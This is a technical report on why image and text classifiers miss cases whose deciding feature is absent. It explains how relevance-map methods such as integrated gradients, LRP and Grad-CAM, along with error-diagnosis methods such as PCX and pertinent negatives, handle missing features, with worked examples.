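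A classifier trained on a large and varied set of images can still do worse on atypical members of a class. *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology Image Analysis* reviews a test of Moleanalyzer Pro, a commercial system trained on more than 150,000 images, on melanomas of different types and locations. The system performed well on most of the image sets but less well on melanomas of the mucous membranes and under the nails. The test grouped these atypical melanomas by location, not pigment, so it doesn't give a sensitivity for unpigmented melanoma. If the true sensitivity were near 50%, a test would need about 100 unpigmented melanomas to estimate it to within ten percentage points.

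Hip fractures are a case where the genuine sign can be faint or missing. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a network that caught 98.1% of 643 fractures. It caught 99.6% of the 228 in which the broken bone was severely displaced, but 90.0% of the 38 that a radiologist classed as subtle, missing about four. This gap is statistically significant but much smaller than the one for small pneumothoraces. Subtle fractures are also harder for people to see, and the study doesn't report how well people did on the same 38 images.

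### Hateful posts without slurs

Text classifiers face the same problem when the distinguishing pattern is a word. Many hateful posts contain a slur, so a classifier can learn to rely on slurs and miss a post that expresses contempt for a group in ordinary words. A slur is less incidental than a drain, but it is not as closely tied to its class as pigment is to most melanomas. It often signals hatred, but members of the targeted group may use the word among themselves, and someone condemning a hateful post may quote it.

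In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) designed a way to measure this without labelling subgroups afterwards. They chose 29 abilities that a hate-speech classifier should have, based on earlier research and interviews, and wrote a set of short test posts for each. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) illustrates the principle with "I hate women", which a classifier should flag, and "I hate pizza", which it should not. All the posts in one test have the same correct label, so the classifier gets a separate score for each ability.

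*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages, with 36,582 test posts. It has separate tests for hate expressed through derogatory statements, slurs and profanity. A classifier that does well on slurs and badly on derogatory statements probably depends on the slurs. The suite also includes harmless posts that share words with hateful ones, such as replies that quote hate speech to oppose it. These posts show whether a classifier catches more hate only by flagging every post that mentions a group or contains a strong word.

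Röttger and colleagues found critical weaknesses in two popular commercial systems and in transformer models that were close to the best available in 2020. Those results are too old to show much about how often current systems miss hate without slurs. The tests avoid some of the difficulties with X-rays, because the writers know what each post contains and can write as many examples of a rare form as they need. But because people wrote the posts for the test, a classifier's failure rate on them is not its failure rate on a real platform. To estimate that rate, a moderator would also need to know how many of the platform's hateful posts contain no slur, and can't get that count from a classifier that misses such posts.

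## What a relevance map shows when the deciding feature is missing

Testing a classifier separately on subgroups can show that it often misses patients without a chest drain, but not why it misread a particular X-ray. To find out why, engineers usually look at a relevance map, a heatmap of how much each part of the image contributed to the model's score. Most of the common methods for making these maps assign no relevance to a feature whose value is zero, so a missing feature may not show up on the map.

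### Gradient times input

Let $S_c(x)$ be the logit of class $c$ for an input $x$. The gradient $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the logit changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies it by the feature's value:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model, such as the last layer of a classifier, the gradient of a logit with respect to a feature is that feature's weight. The feature's relevance is therefore its weight times its activation $x_i$, and the relevances add up to the logit minus its bias. If $x_i = 0$, the relevance is zero, however large the weight.

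Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate multiplying the gradient by the input with two investments whose total final capital is $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. An extra dollar adds far more to the total in the second investment. But if someone puts 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, 105,000 dollars of the final capital come from the first and only 10,000 from the second. The gradient measures how much the total would change if an input changed, while gradient times input measures how much each input contributes to the total. A missing feature, such as a hidden bicycle, can therefore have a large gradient and still contribute nothing.

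A feature that is present can also get zero relevance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient-based map gives the feature no relevance, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

### Integrated gradients

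Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, avoids this problem. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, often called the baseline, to the actual input:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the flat example, with a reference of 0, the feature gets the full relevance of 1. In general, the relevances add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness.

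*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the relevance formula into the input's difference from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. When the difference is zero, so is the relevance. A feature with a value of zero therefore gets no relevance with the common baseline of zero, but it can get some if the baseline contains the feature.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

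Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the logit and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to their contributions, $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$. The simplest practical version is the epsilon rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + b_j$$

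The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by numbers close to zero. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* points out that the bias $b_j$ absorbs part of the relevance, so that part never reaches the input. Ancona and colleagues prove that this rule matches gradient times input when the network uses only ReLUs, units that output zero when their total is negative.

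Another version treats positive and negative contributions separately, with $\alpha + \beta = 1$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} + \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right) R_j$$

Both rules give nothing to an input of zero, because every $z_{ij}$ for that input is zero.

Two other rules, which engineers mostly apply close to the pixels, can give relevance to a zero. The box rule, as Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, write it, applies to inputs with a lowest possible value $l_i$ and a highest possible value $h_i$. It replaces $z_{ij}$ with

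$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^+ - h_i w_{ij}^-$$

where $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. For a pixel at its lowest value of zero, this leaves $-h_i w_{ij}^-$, which is positive if the weight is negative. In effect, the rule compares each pixel with whichever extreme value would activate unit $j$ least.

The flat rule divides a unit's relevance equally among its inputs, regardless of their values. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) describes its use in the lowest layers. Under this rule, colour on an empty pixel shows only that some unit covering that area received relevance.

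### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM usually works on the last convolutional layer, where each channel $k$ has an activation $A^k_{uv}$ at every position $(u,v)$ of a coarse grid. It gives each channel a weight, the average gradient over all $Z$ positions, and then adds up the weighted channels:

$$g_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad M_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k g_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

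In Grad-CAM, a channel whose activation is zero at a position adds nothing to the map there. Grad-CAM also sets negative totals across channels to zero, so the map cannot show evidence against a class.

### Mapping the cyclist behind the van

The two-class model for road users gives a worked example. Its features are a visible bicycle ($a$), walking legs ($b$) and a human figure ($s$), and its logits are

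$$l_A = 3a - 3b + s \quad\text{(cyclist)}, \qquad l_B = -3a + 3b + s + 0.5 \quad\text{(pedestrian)}$$

Ancona and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, gradient times input, integrated gradients with a zero reference and LRP with the epsilon rule give the same relevances, so one calculation covers all three. The last rows of each group below are contrastive maps, which divide the difference between two logits among the input features.

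| Picture | Score | $a$ | $b$ | $s$ | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hidden (0, 0, 1) | cyclist | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| | cyclist − pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leg showing (0, 0.6, 1) | cyclist | 0 | −1.8 | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| | pedestrian | 0 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| | cyclist − pedestrian | 0 | −3.6 | 0 | −0.5 | −4.1 |

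When the van hides the bicycle and no leg is visible, the bias of −0.5 decides the label, and it belongs to no part of the picture. The map for "pedestrian" marks only the human figure, and the map for "cyclist" marks it just as strongly, so the figure cancels out and the contrastive map is completely blank. A reader who saw only the "pedestrian" map could easily conclude that the figure led to the label.

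When a leg is visible, the contrastive map gives it a relevance of −3.6. The map correctly marks the leg, which makes the model more confident in "pedestrian". But covering the leg would not correct the label, because the model outputs "pedestrian" even without it. If the bicycle were revealed instead, the activations would be (1, 0.6, 1), the difference between the logits would be 1.9, and the model would output "cyclist" with a probability of 87% despite the leg.

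Grad-CAM is harder to use here because it removes negative values. It gives a blank map for both pictures when applied to the "cyclist" logit minus the "pedestrian" logit. The leg appears only if the engineer subtracts the logits in the opposite order.

The plain gradient of the logit difference with respect to the bicycle feature is 6 even when $a = 0$. Because the last layer is linear, the gradient is 6 for every picture, so it describes the model in general rather than this error. If a ReLU computes the bicycle feature and is off, no gradient passes back through it to the pixels.

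### How the reference input changes the map

The missing bicycle can appear in the relevance map if we use a different reference input. For the logit difference, integrated gradients computes each feature's relevance as its weight times its value minus its reference value, with the subtraction done first. The table shows the results for the first picture, (0, 0, 1), with four different references.

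| Reference | Missing bicycle ($a$) | Missing legs ($b$) | Figure ($s$) | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing present (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical cyclist (1, 0, 1) | −6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Typical pedestrian (0, 1, 1) | 0 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Average over the last two | −3 | +3 | 0 | 0 |

Every row uses the same picture and model. The logit difference is 5.5 for a typical cyclist and −0.5 for this one, and the map attributes the whole change of −6 to the missing bicycle. Compared with a typical pedestrian, the picture lacks legs, which counts in favour of "cyclist". Averaging the two results shows both absences, with equal and opposite effects.

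A relevance map that compares an image with a baseline can show a missing feature only if the baseline contains it. The standard advice is to choose a baseline that lacks such features. Sundararajan and colleagues use the baseline to represent the absence of a cause and recommend one with a score near zero, such as a black image for object recognition. This is sensible for finding which visible features raised a score, but it cannot reveal a feature that the image and the baseline both lack.

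*Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) states that the method assigns no relevance to anything the input and the baseline have in common. The paper applies the method to particle physics, where some measurements can never be zero, so it requires a baseline that comes from the real data and makes physical sense.

A real photograph of a cyclist would meet both requirements, but it would be a poor reference at the level of pixels because its road, clothing and lighting would also differ from those in the picture with the van. Integrated gradients would spread relevance over all of those differences. The table's −6 is free of them because it comes from comparing three activations instead of pixels. Some methods similarly compare an input's activations with typical values for its class.

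### Empty space in digits

Empty space often receives relevance in maps of handwritten digits. Samek and colleagues computed two LRP maps for the same images of a 3, using a network trained on MNIST. In the map for "3", the horizontal bar and the missing strokes on the left supported the label. They made the map for "9" by passing relevance back as if the network had chosen that class. In that map, the gap at the upper left counted against "9", because a 9 has a stroke there that closes its loop, while the gap at the lower left counted in its favour, because a 9 has no stroke there either.

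They add that a network can learn that missing strokes matter only from the right examples. Without any 3s in the training data, it would have no reason to use missing strokes on the left to tell a 3 from an 8 or a 9.

This is consistent with the rule that a zero gets no relevance, because a blank pixel need not have the value zero. In the invented digit model from the start of this report, the top stroke $t$ has a weight of −3 for "4" and 3 for "9". If $t$ is a single pixel, with 0 for blank paper and 1 for ink, gradient times input gives it no relevance for either class when it is blank.

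If we instead store the same pixel as $u = 2t - 1$, blank is −1 and ink is 1. The term $-3t$ in the logit for "4" becomes $-1.5u - 1.5$, and the term $3t$ for "9" becomes $1.5u + 1.5$. The model's outputs don't change, but the blank pixel now gets +1.5 for "4" and −1.5 for "9". These are the signs that *On Pixel-Wise Explanations* reports for the opening of a real 4. Moving the zero point changes the implicit reference from blank paper to half-inked paper, so the blank pixel now differs from the reference.

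The box rule does something similar without changing the stored values. At $t = 0$, its numerator is 3 for "4", because the rule compares the blank pixel with a fully inked one. For "9", the weight is positive, so the rule compares the pixel with a blank one and the numerator is zero.

On one network, Ancona and colleagues found that integrated gradients also gave high relevance to the blank centre of a handwritten 0. The method gives no relevance to a pixel equal to its baseline, so the stored background in those images must have differed from the baseline. When they replaced pixels one by one in the order given by this map, the output at first changed more slowly than with a map made by testing each pixel separately, but after about 20 pixels it changed more. They suggest that no single blank pixel in the centre matters much, but that many together do.

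Digits also suit relevance maps because a gap that marks one class is often filled by a visible stroke in another. A 4 that lacks its opening has ink at the top. In the invented model with 0 for blank, the difference between "4" and "9" is $3 - 6t$, so a contrastive map of the closed 4 assigns −6 to that ink and correctly locates the cause. The unclosed zeros that Raymaekers and colleagues describe are harder to map because the missing piece of the circle is blank paper, which appears on the map only if the method assigns relevance to blank areas.

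### Why photographs have no neutral value

Blank paper means the same thing in nearly every image of a digit, but no colour has such a consistent meaning in photographs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose pixels get no relevance when measured against a black image, although they almost certainly helped the model recognise it. The error is more serious for skin lesions. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for its skin cancer images because melanomas are often dark, so the method would give the lesion almost no importance.

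Using another colour as the baseline only moves the problem, since *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) notes that any constant baseline makes its own colour unimportant. The paper's alternative, expected gradients, averages the relevances over many reference images from a dataset. The last row of the table of references does the same with two images. A black image is also unlike the images most models are trained on. According to *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), this makes explanations measured against it seem irrelevant.

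A better colour would not solve the problem in the cyclist example, because the pixels where the bicycle should be show a van. Hesse and colleagues make this objection to earlier work by Dhurandhar and colleagues, whose image experiments used only binary images of digits and treated black pixels as absence. In a photograph, a black region may be an object, so it is unclear whether a model responds to the black pixels or to the lack of something else.

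Occlusion, which replaces one region of the image at a time with grey and records the change in the score, has the same limitation. An engineer can use it to measure the effect of the van or the rider's helmet, but not the effect of a bicycle that is already out of sight.

### Maps that hardly depend on the class

A contrastive map is useful only if the maps for the two classes differ in the right places. Gu and colleagues found that standard LRP maps for different classes were almost identical. They tested three networks trained on ImageNet, using the box rule in the first layer and a rule that counts only positive contributions in the layers above. For each image, they drew maps for the three most probable classes and for ten others chosen at random from the top 100. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the map for each class marked both animals.

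In *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019) explain why LRP maps for different classes look similar. Only active units can receive relevance, and the same units are active whichever class the engineer asks about. They illustrate this with a small network in which one unit contributes strongly to two classes and another unit separates them. LRP gives most of the relevance to the shared unit, much as the map for "pedestrian" marked the human figure.

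The finding depends partly on the choice of rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues agree that LRP is barely class-specific when it applies one rule to every layer. They recommend using the epsilon rule near the output, the rule that separates positive and negative contributions in the convolutional layers, and often the flat rule near the pixels. In their example picture of a cat and a dog, this combination gives clearly different maps for the two animals.

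They also warn that the separating rule can reverse signs when a logit is negative. For the cyclist with a visible leg, the "cyclist" logit is −0.8, and only the human figure contributes positively to it. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the rule assigns the whole −0.8 to the figure and nothing to the leg. The map then shows the figure as evidence against "cyclist", although it is the only evidence in favour. This is a particular danger when studying errors, because the true class often has a low logit.

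Gu and colleagues' solution is contrastive LRP. It computes a second map, $R_{\text{dual}}$, by dividing the same score equally among all the other classes, and subtracts it:

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\ R - R_{\text{dual}})$$

The subtraction removed the elephant from the map for "zebra". But maps for similar classes remained similar, which makes them less useful for explaining errors between look-alikes such as 4 and 9. In a test that covered the most relevant spot in each image, contrastive LRP did only slightly better than standard LRP on one of two networks.

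Iwana and colleagues object to subtracting every other class equally, since this can remove relevance that the target class deserves. Their version starts from the gradient of the softmax probability instead, giving the target class $t$ and every other class $n$ the starting relevances

$$R_t = p_t(1 - p_t), \qquad R_n = -p_t\,p_n$$

For the closed 4 in the invented three-class model, contrastive LRP would divide the subtraction equally between "9" and "7". The softmax version puts 98% of it on "9", the class that the model confused with "4". The softmax version works poorly when the target object fills the whole picture or only a small part of it.

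Neither version shows the hidden bicycle, because both subtract maps that cover the same active units, and the bicycle unit is inactive. If we apply contrastive LRP to the cyclist model with Gu and colleagues' positive-only rule and ignore the biases, as they do, the map for "pedestrian" is blank for the first picture and marks only the leg for the second.

### Mapping the same class on other images

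Hesse and colleagues propose looking for the missing feature in images that contain it. If a feature's absence supports class $t$, a map for $t$ should give that feature negative relevance in an image that shows it. They call this non-target attribution, because the image belongs to a different class from the one the map explains. The "pedestrian" logit contains the term $-3a$, so its map gives the bicycle zero relevance for a hidden cyclist but −3 for a typical cyclist.

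In the small network that detects images without a green pixel, the usual map for the "no green pixel" output marked only the red and blue pixels, which keep that output active. When the image had a green pixel, the map for the same output marked that pixel as negative. A counterfactual method, which looks for the content that would change the label if swapped between images, also found the green pixel but could not show whether its presence or absence mattered.

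Relevance maps show what the model has learned to count against a class, but an engineer still has to establish that the absence of the deciding feature caused a particular error. Hesse and colleagues note that negative relevance alone does not prove that a network encodes an absence, since relevance maps can be noisy. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient-based methods often got the sign of the relevance wrong on a large image network.

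### Reading the map of an error

An engineer can investigate a wrong label by starting with the contrastive map for the true class minus the predicted class and comparing its sum with the actual logit difference. For the cyclist with only her upper body visible, the map sums to zero, but the logit difference is −0.5. The biases account for this gap, which suggests that the model fell back on its default class.

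The colour scale can hide how little evidence a relevance map contains. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations* describes dividing each map by its own largest value and warns that noise can then dominate a map with little real evidence. Using the same scale for many images keeps a nearly blank map looking blank.

A blank contrast does not identify the missing feature. It does not even show that the label is wrong, because a pedestrian with hidden legs has the same blank map and the right label.

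If the map instead marks a feature of the predicted class, such as the leg, the engineer can cover that feature and run the model again. If the model then predicts the correct label, the error depended on that feature. If the label stays the same, as it does for the cyclist, the input may also lack evidence for the true class, and the map cannot show that absence.

Sometimes the map marks something incidental. For example, if someone pasted the source tag from a horse picture onto a photograph of a car, the map might mark the tag. The model has then probably learned a shortcut for the predicted class. A shortcut for the *true* class is harder to find, because the error occurs when the shortcut is missing. If the model misses a collapsed lung in a patient who has no chest drain, the map cannot mark a drain. Evidence that the model relies on drains has to come from other X-rays, where a drain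 is visible and the model's diagnosis is correct.

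## Diagnosing a missing feature by comparison with typical cases

If a network usually responds to a chest drain when it recognises a collapsed lung, comparing a missed case with typical ones can show that this response is missing. Several methods make such comparisons, but they differ in what they compare an image with and whether they need to know its true class.

### Surprise and expectation

Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, in *Explaining Failure*, compare each channel in a network's last convolutional layer with its usual behaviour for the image's true class. They score channel $n$ by multiplying its activation $A_{ij}(n)$ at each position by the gradient there, then averaging over the $H \times W$ positions:

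$$\alpha_n = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}(n)}\,A_{ij}(n)$$

Here $S_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Running all the training images through the network gives a distribution of scores for every pair of class and channel. VGG16 has 512 channels in this layer and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so there are 512,000 distributions.

To check that the score measures importance, the researchers switched off VGG16's channels in order from highest score to lowest and recorded how fast its accuracy fell. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 0.042. Ranking the channels by Grad-CAM's weights gave 0.079, and a random order gave 0.685.

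The distributions are skewed, so the method uses percentiles to decide what is unusual. A channel shows *surprise* if its score is above the 99.9th percentile for the true class, and *expectation* if it is below the 0.1th. An expectation counts only if the channel's average for that class is higher than the average over all channels. Otherwise the method would report shortfalls in channels that usually score low for that class.

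A single number, $\beta$, summarises how far the whole image departs from the class averages $\mu_{cn}$:

$$\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(\alpha_n - \mu_{cn})$$

The cyclist model gives a small example if we treat its three features as channels and the typical cyclist as the class average. These are the scores for "cyclist":

| Picture | Bicycle | Legs | Figure | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
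| Typical cyclist | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bicycle hidden | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Bicycle hidden, leg showing | 0 | −1.8 | 1 | −1.6 |

The method reports the missing bicycle as an expectation. It doesn't report the leg, because the leg's score is too low to count as a surprise and the legs channel's average for cyclists, 0, is too low to count as an expectation.

### Do most errors come from missing features?

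Hartley's group computed $\beta$ for the ImageNet validation images. For VGG16, $\beta$ was negative for 86.6% of the misclassified images and 45.9% of the correctly classified ones. For ResNet50, the figures were 90.2% and 47.7%. They conclude that most errors happen because an image lacks features the network expects, not because something else in the image outweighs those features.

But $\beta$ is almost the same measurement as the true class's logit. Within each class, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.998 for VGG16 and 0.999 for ResNet50, where 1 means an identical order. The arithmetic explains why. ResNet50 averages each channel over its positions and then applies one linear layer. For activations taken just before that average, the channel scores add up to the logit minus its bias, divided by the number of positions. Subtracting the class averages leaves

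$$\beta = \frac{S_c - \bar{S}_c}{N H W}$$

where $\bar{S}_c$ is the average logit for the class in training. In the cyclist model, hiding the bicycle lowers the logit from 4 to 1, and dividing the change of −3 by three channels gives the −1 in the table. VGG16 has more layers after its last convolution, each with its own biases, so there the relation is only approximate.

The finding therefore largely restates that misclassified images have low logits for their true class. This isn't quite a tautology, because a network can also make an error when the true class's logit is normal but another class's is higher. In 86.6% of VGG16's errors and 90.2% of ResNet50's, however, $\beta$ was negative, meaning that the true class scored below its training average.

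A low score still doesn't establish that a feature is missing. Features that count against the class also lower the score. The cyclist's leg, for example, lowers $\beta$ from −1 to −1.6. Low scores are also common among correctly classified images. The paper's later figures imply that VGG16 misclassified about 14,200 of the 50,000 validation images. Roughly 12,300 of those had a negative $\beta$, but so did about 16,400 correctly classified images.

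Measuring the feature separately from the logit gives better evidence. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* did this by taking features from a second network and searching for the ones that best predicted the first network's errors. For purses, one such feature responded to the buckle. The error rate was 30.9% for all purses and 41.8% for those with a low value of this feature, a group that contained 64% of the errors. This group therefore made up about 47% of the purses, and the error rate among the others was about 21%.

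The network misclassified purses without a buckle twice as often as purses with one. But it still recognised most purses without a buckle, and it misclassified about a fifth of those with one. Purses without buckles may also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the missing buckle caused the errors.

### What the individual channels add

Averaging the channel scores into $\beta$ loses information about individual channels. An engineer can take the channel that fell furthest short and look at the training images of the true class that activate it most. Those images showed leaves for a misclassified picture of a partridge among bare branches, and the bow for one of a small, distant violin.

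One misclassified picture showed a gila monster, a kind of lizard, on red ground. The channel responded to pale ground around the animal. When the researchers recoloured the red ground white, the network classified the picture correctly. This is direct evidence that the missing pale ground mattered and that the network had learned a shortcut, but it comes from a single picture edited by hand. The paper doesn't report how often such additions work.

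In errors with a high $\beta$, by contrast, the network usually confused the true class with a similar one, such as a moving van with a trailer truck or a barbershop with a barber chair. Since barbershops contain barber chairs, some of these answers may have been right for the picture.

The researchers could test surprises on a larger scale because removing something from a picture is easier than adding it. The network had labelled one photograph of goldfish "roundworm", although ordinary relevance maps showed it responding to the fish. The lowest fish in the picture strongly activated a channel that responded to wheels in the training images. Covering that fish changed the label to "goldfish".

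To automate this, they divided each misclassified image into small regions, found those that most affected its most surprising channel, and filled them with the average colour. This corrected 5,116 of VGG16's errors, or about 36%. Using ordinary gradients to choose the regions corrected 4,554, or about 32%.

The researchers tried 44 combinations of region size and number of covered regions, and these totals include every image that at least one combination corrected. The best single combination corrected 1,459 images, about 10%, compared with 1,180 for ordinary gradients. The researchers did not compare either method with covering regions at random.

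The repairs also suggest that many errors have more than one cause. Covering a region can't restore a missing feature, yet it corrected 36% of the errors. Only 13.4% of the errors had a nonnegative $\beta$, so at least 22% had both a low score for the true class and something in the picture whose removal corrected the label.

It is less clear why covering the surprising regions works. If the score uses the true class's gradient, as its link with that class's logit implies, a surprising channel gives the true class unusually strong support. Covering it should then make the error worse, unless the same region also supports the rival through other channels. The researchers could not explain one case, in which the surprising channel in a picture of velvet labelled "swimming trunks" was one that responds to jigsaws.

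Both the diagnosis and the repairs need the true label, as do several newer methods that compare a misclassified image with a corrected version of itself. Chowdhury and colleagues generated the changes that would turn a misread 4 into a recognised one, and applied the same method to a checked coat labelled "shirt", in a dataset where many shirts are checked. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) takes the difference between the network's internal maps before and after such a correction to separate the regions that supported the wrong class from those that support the right one. *Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (2025) compares an image's features with reconstructed target features at several layers.

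### The green-pixel model

Non-target attribution maps a class's score on images of other classes. Hesse and colleagues demonstrated it on a network small enough to inspect completely. They generated 20,000 black images of 32 × 32 pixels, each with 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red, blue or both. Half the images also had one green pixel, and the network had to tell the two halves apart.

The network had two layers of two channels each and no biases. One channel in the first layer learned to respond to red and blue, and the other to green. The output for "no green pixel" added the red and blue channel and subtracted the green one. With invented weights, we can write its logit as

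$$0.1r - 3g$$

where $r$ is the number of red and blue pixels and $g$ is 1 if there is a green pixel.

An image with ten red and blue pixels and no green one has a logit of 1. An ordinary relevance map, measured against a black reference image, gives each of the ten pixels a relevance of 0.1 and every other pixel 0. The map divides the score correctly, but those ten pixels occur in both classes, so they don't explain the choice between them. There is also no obvious place to mark the missing green pixel, because it could have been any of about 1,000 black pixels.

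Adding a green pixel lowers the logit to −2, and a map of the same output gives that pixel a relevance of −3.

Feature visualisation by minimisation finds the same feature without starting from a particular image. Engineers often study a unit by searching for inputs that activate it most, which for this output would return red and blue pixels. Hesse and colleagues search for the input that activates unit $j$ least:

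$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x z_j(x)$$

In the small network, this search returned the green pixel. The value $z_j$ is the unit's total before its activation function, because a ReLU would turn every negative total into zero and make a suppressed unit look the same as an inactive one.

Minimisation works well with non-target maps because it can suggest which features suppress a class. An engineer can then draw the maps only for images that contain those features, which saves computation. But a suppressing feature need not be informative. In the same network, red pixels lowered the output for "green pixel" even though they did not help to separate the classes.

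### The smallest addition that changes the label

A pertinent negative is something whose absence keeps an input in its predicted class. Dhurandhar and colleagues borrow the term from medicine, where a doctor may diagnose flu instead of pneumonia partly because the patient has no chills and isn't coughing up phlegm. Their search for the smallest addition $\delta$ that changes the label starts from an input $x$ and its *predicted* class $t$, and minimises

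$$a\,f(\delta) + \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\lVert x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

where $f$ compares the predicted class's logit with the highest of the others:

$$f(\delta) = \max\Big(l_t(x+\delta) - \max_{i\neq t} l_i(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

Minimising $f$ pushes some other class ahead by up to a chosen margin $\kappa$. The two middle terms keep the addition small and confined to few pixels. The last term uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. The autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar shapes badly, so this term discourages additions that don't look like parts of digits. The constants $a$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms.

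For a handwritten 3, the method found that adding a short horizontal line at the top would make the network classify the digit as a 5. Across three datasets, every addition it found changed the prediction. This mainly shows that the search worked, since the method looks for additions that change the prediction.

A more useful test used 45 company invoices that a network had sorted into low, medium and high risk. Experts judged 94.7% of the pertinent negatives acceptable. One invoice was low risk because the vendor was registered with the company and had a business identification number. The method found that a vendor in a high-risk country would have raised the risk, and an expert agreed.

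The method can identify the bicycle as the cyclist's missing feature. The label changes from "pedestrian" to "cyclist" once the bicycle activation in the model's features exceeds 0.08, or 0.68 if the leg is visible. But the method gives the same answer for a pedestrian with hidden legs, so it shows what would change the label without showing whether the label is wrong.

With more than two classes, the nearest alternative may not be the true class. The method also allows only additions, so it cannot give the correct explanation for a closed 4, because opening the top means removing ink. In the invented digit model, the closed 4 already has all three features, so nothing can be added.

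### Prototypes of how a class is recognised

In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) compare how a network reached a prediction with the ways it usually reaches that prediction. Their method, PCX, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate how much each channel in a layer contributed to the predicted class. The result is a list of relevances, $\nu$, with one entry per channel. Each channel stands for a concept, such as feathers or the colour red.

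PCX first collects these lists for a class's training images and fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to them:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\,\mathcal{N}(\nu;\ \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

The centre of each distribution, $\mu_i^k$, is a prototype. A class can have several, such as flamingos standing in water and flamingos seen from close up. For a new image, PCX returns the log-likelihood, $\log p^k(\nu)$, which is low for an unusual prediction. It also returns the difference $\nu - \mu_i^k$, which shows what concepts the network used more or less than in the prototype.

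In the main example, the network labelled a flamingo correctly but gave the label a slightly low likelihood. It relied more on water and less on redness than usual, so an engineer can infer that the expected colour was weak.

Relevances detected unusual images better than activations did. The researchers tested three networks on groups of related ImageNet classes, scoring how well each measure picked out images from another class in the group. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.83 for relevances and between 0.56 and 0.61 for average activations.

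PCX also did well at detecting images from unrelated datasets. For networks trained on bird species, its average AUROC was 0.980, compared with 0.920 for the highest softmax probability. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, a score calculated from all the logits did slightly better than PCX. These tests used images from new classes, so they don't measure how well PCX detects unusual members of a known class.

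The comparison failed in one of these tests. A network labelled a blurry, unrelated picture "Windsor tie", and PCX found the prediction typical because many of the training pictures of ties were low-resolution and the network had learned to use blur to recognise them. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the failure at least exposes this flaw in the network. They also warn that the fitted distributions become unstable when a class has few examples, which would make rare forms of a class harder to model.

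### Clustering the relevance maps

SpRAy, short for spectral relevance analysis, searches for such flaws across a whole dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues calculate a relevance map for every image of interest and shrink the maps to the same small size. They then apply spectral clustering, which groups the maps using the eigenvalues of a matrix of their similarities. A large jump between successive eigenvalues suggests that the groups are well separated. A person then examines the groups and decides what the maps in each have in common.

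On the horse photographs, SpRAy found four groups for the older Fisher-vector model: one for horses with riders, one for hurdles, and two for the source tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. It probably split the tagged pictures because the tag falls in a different part of the map for each format. PCX compares channels instead of positions, so it would be less likely to split one strategy into two groups.

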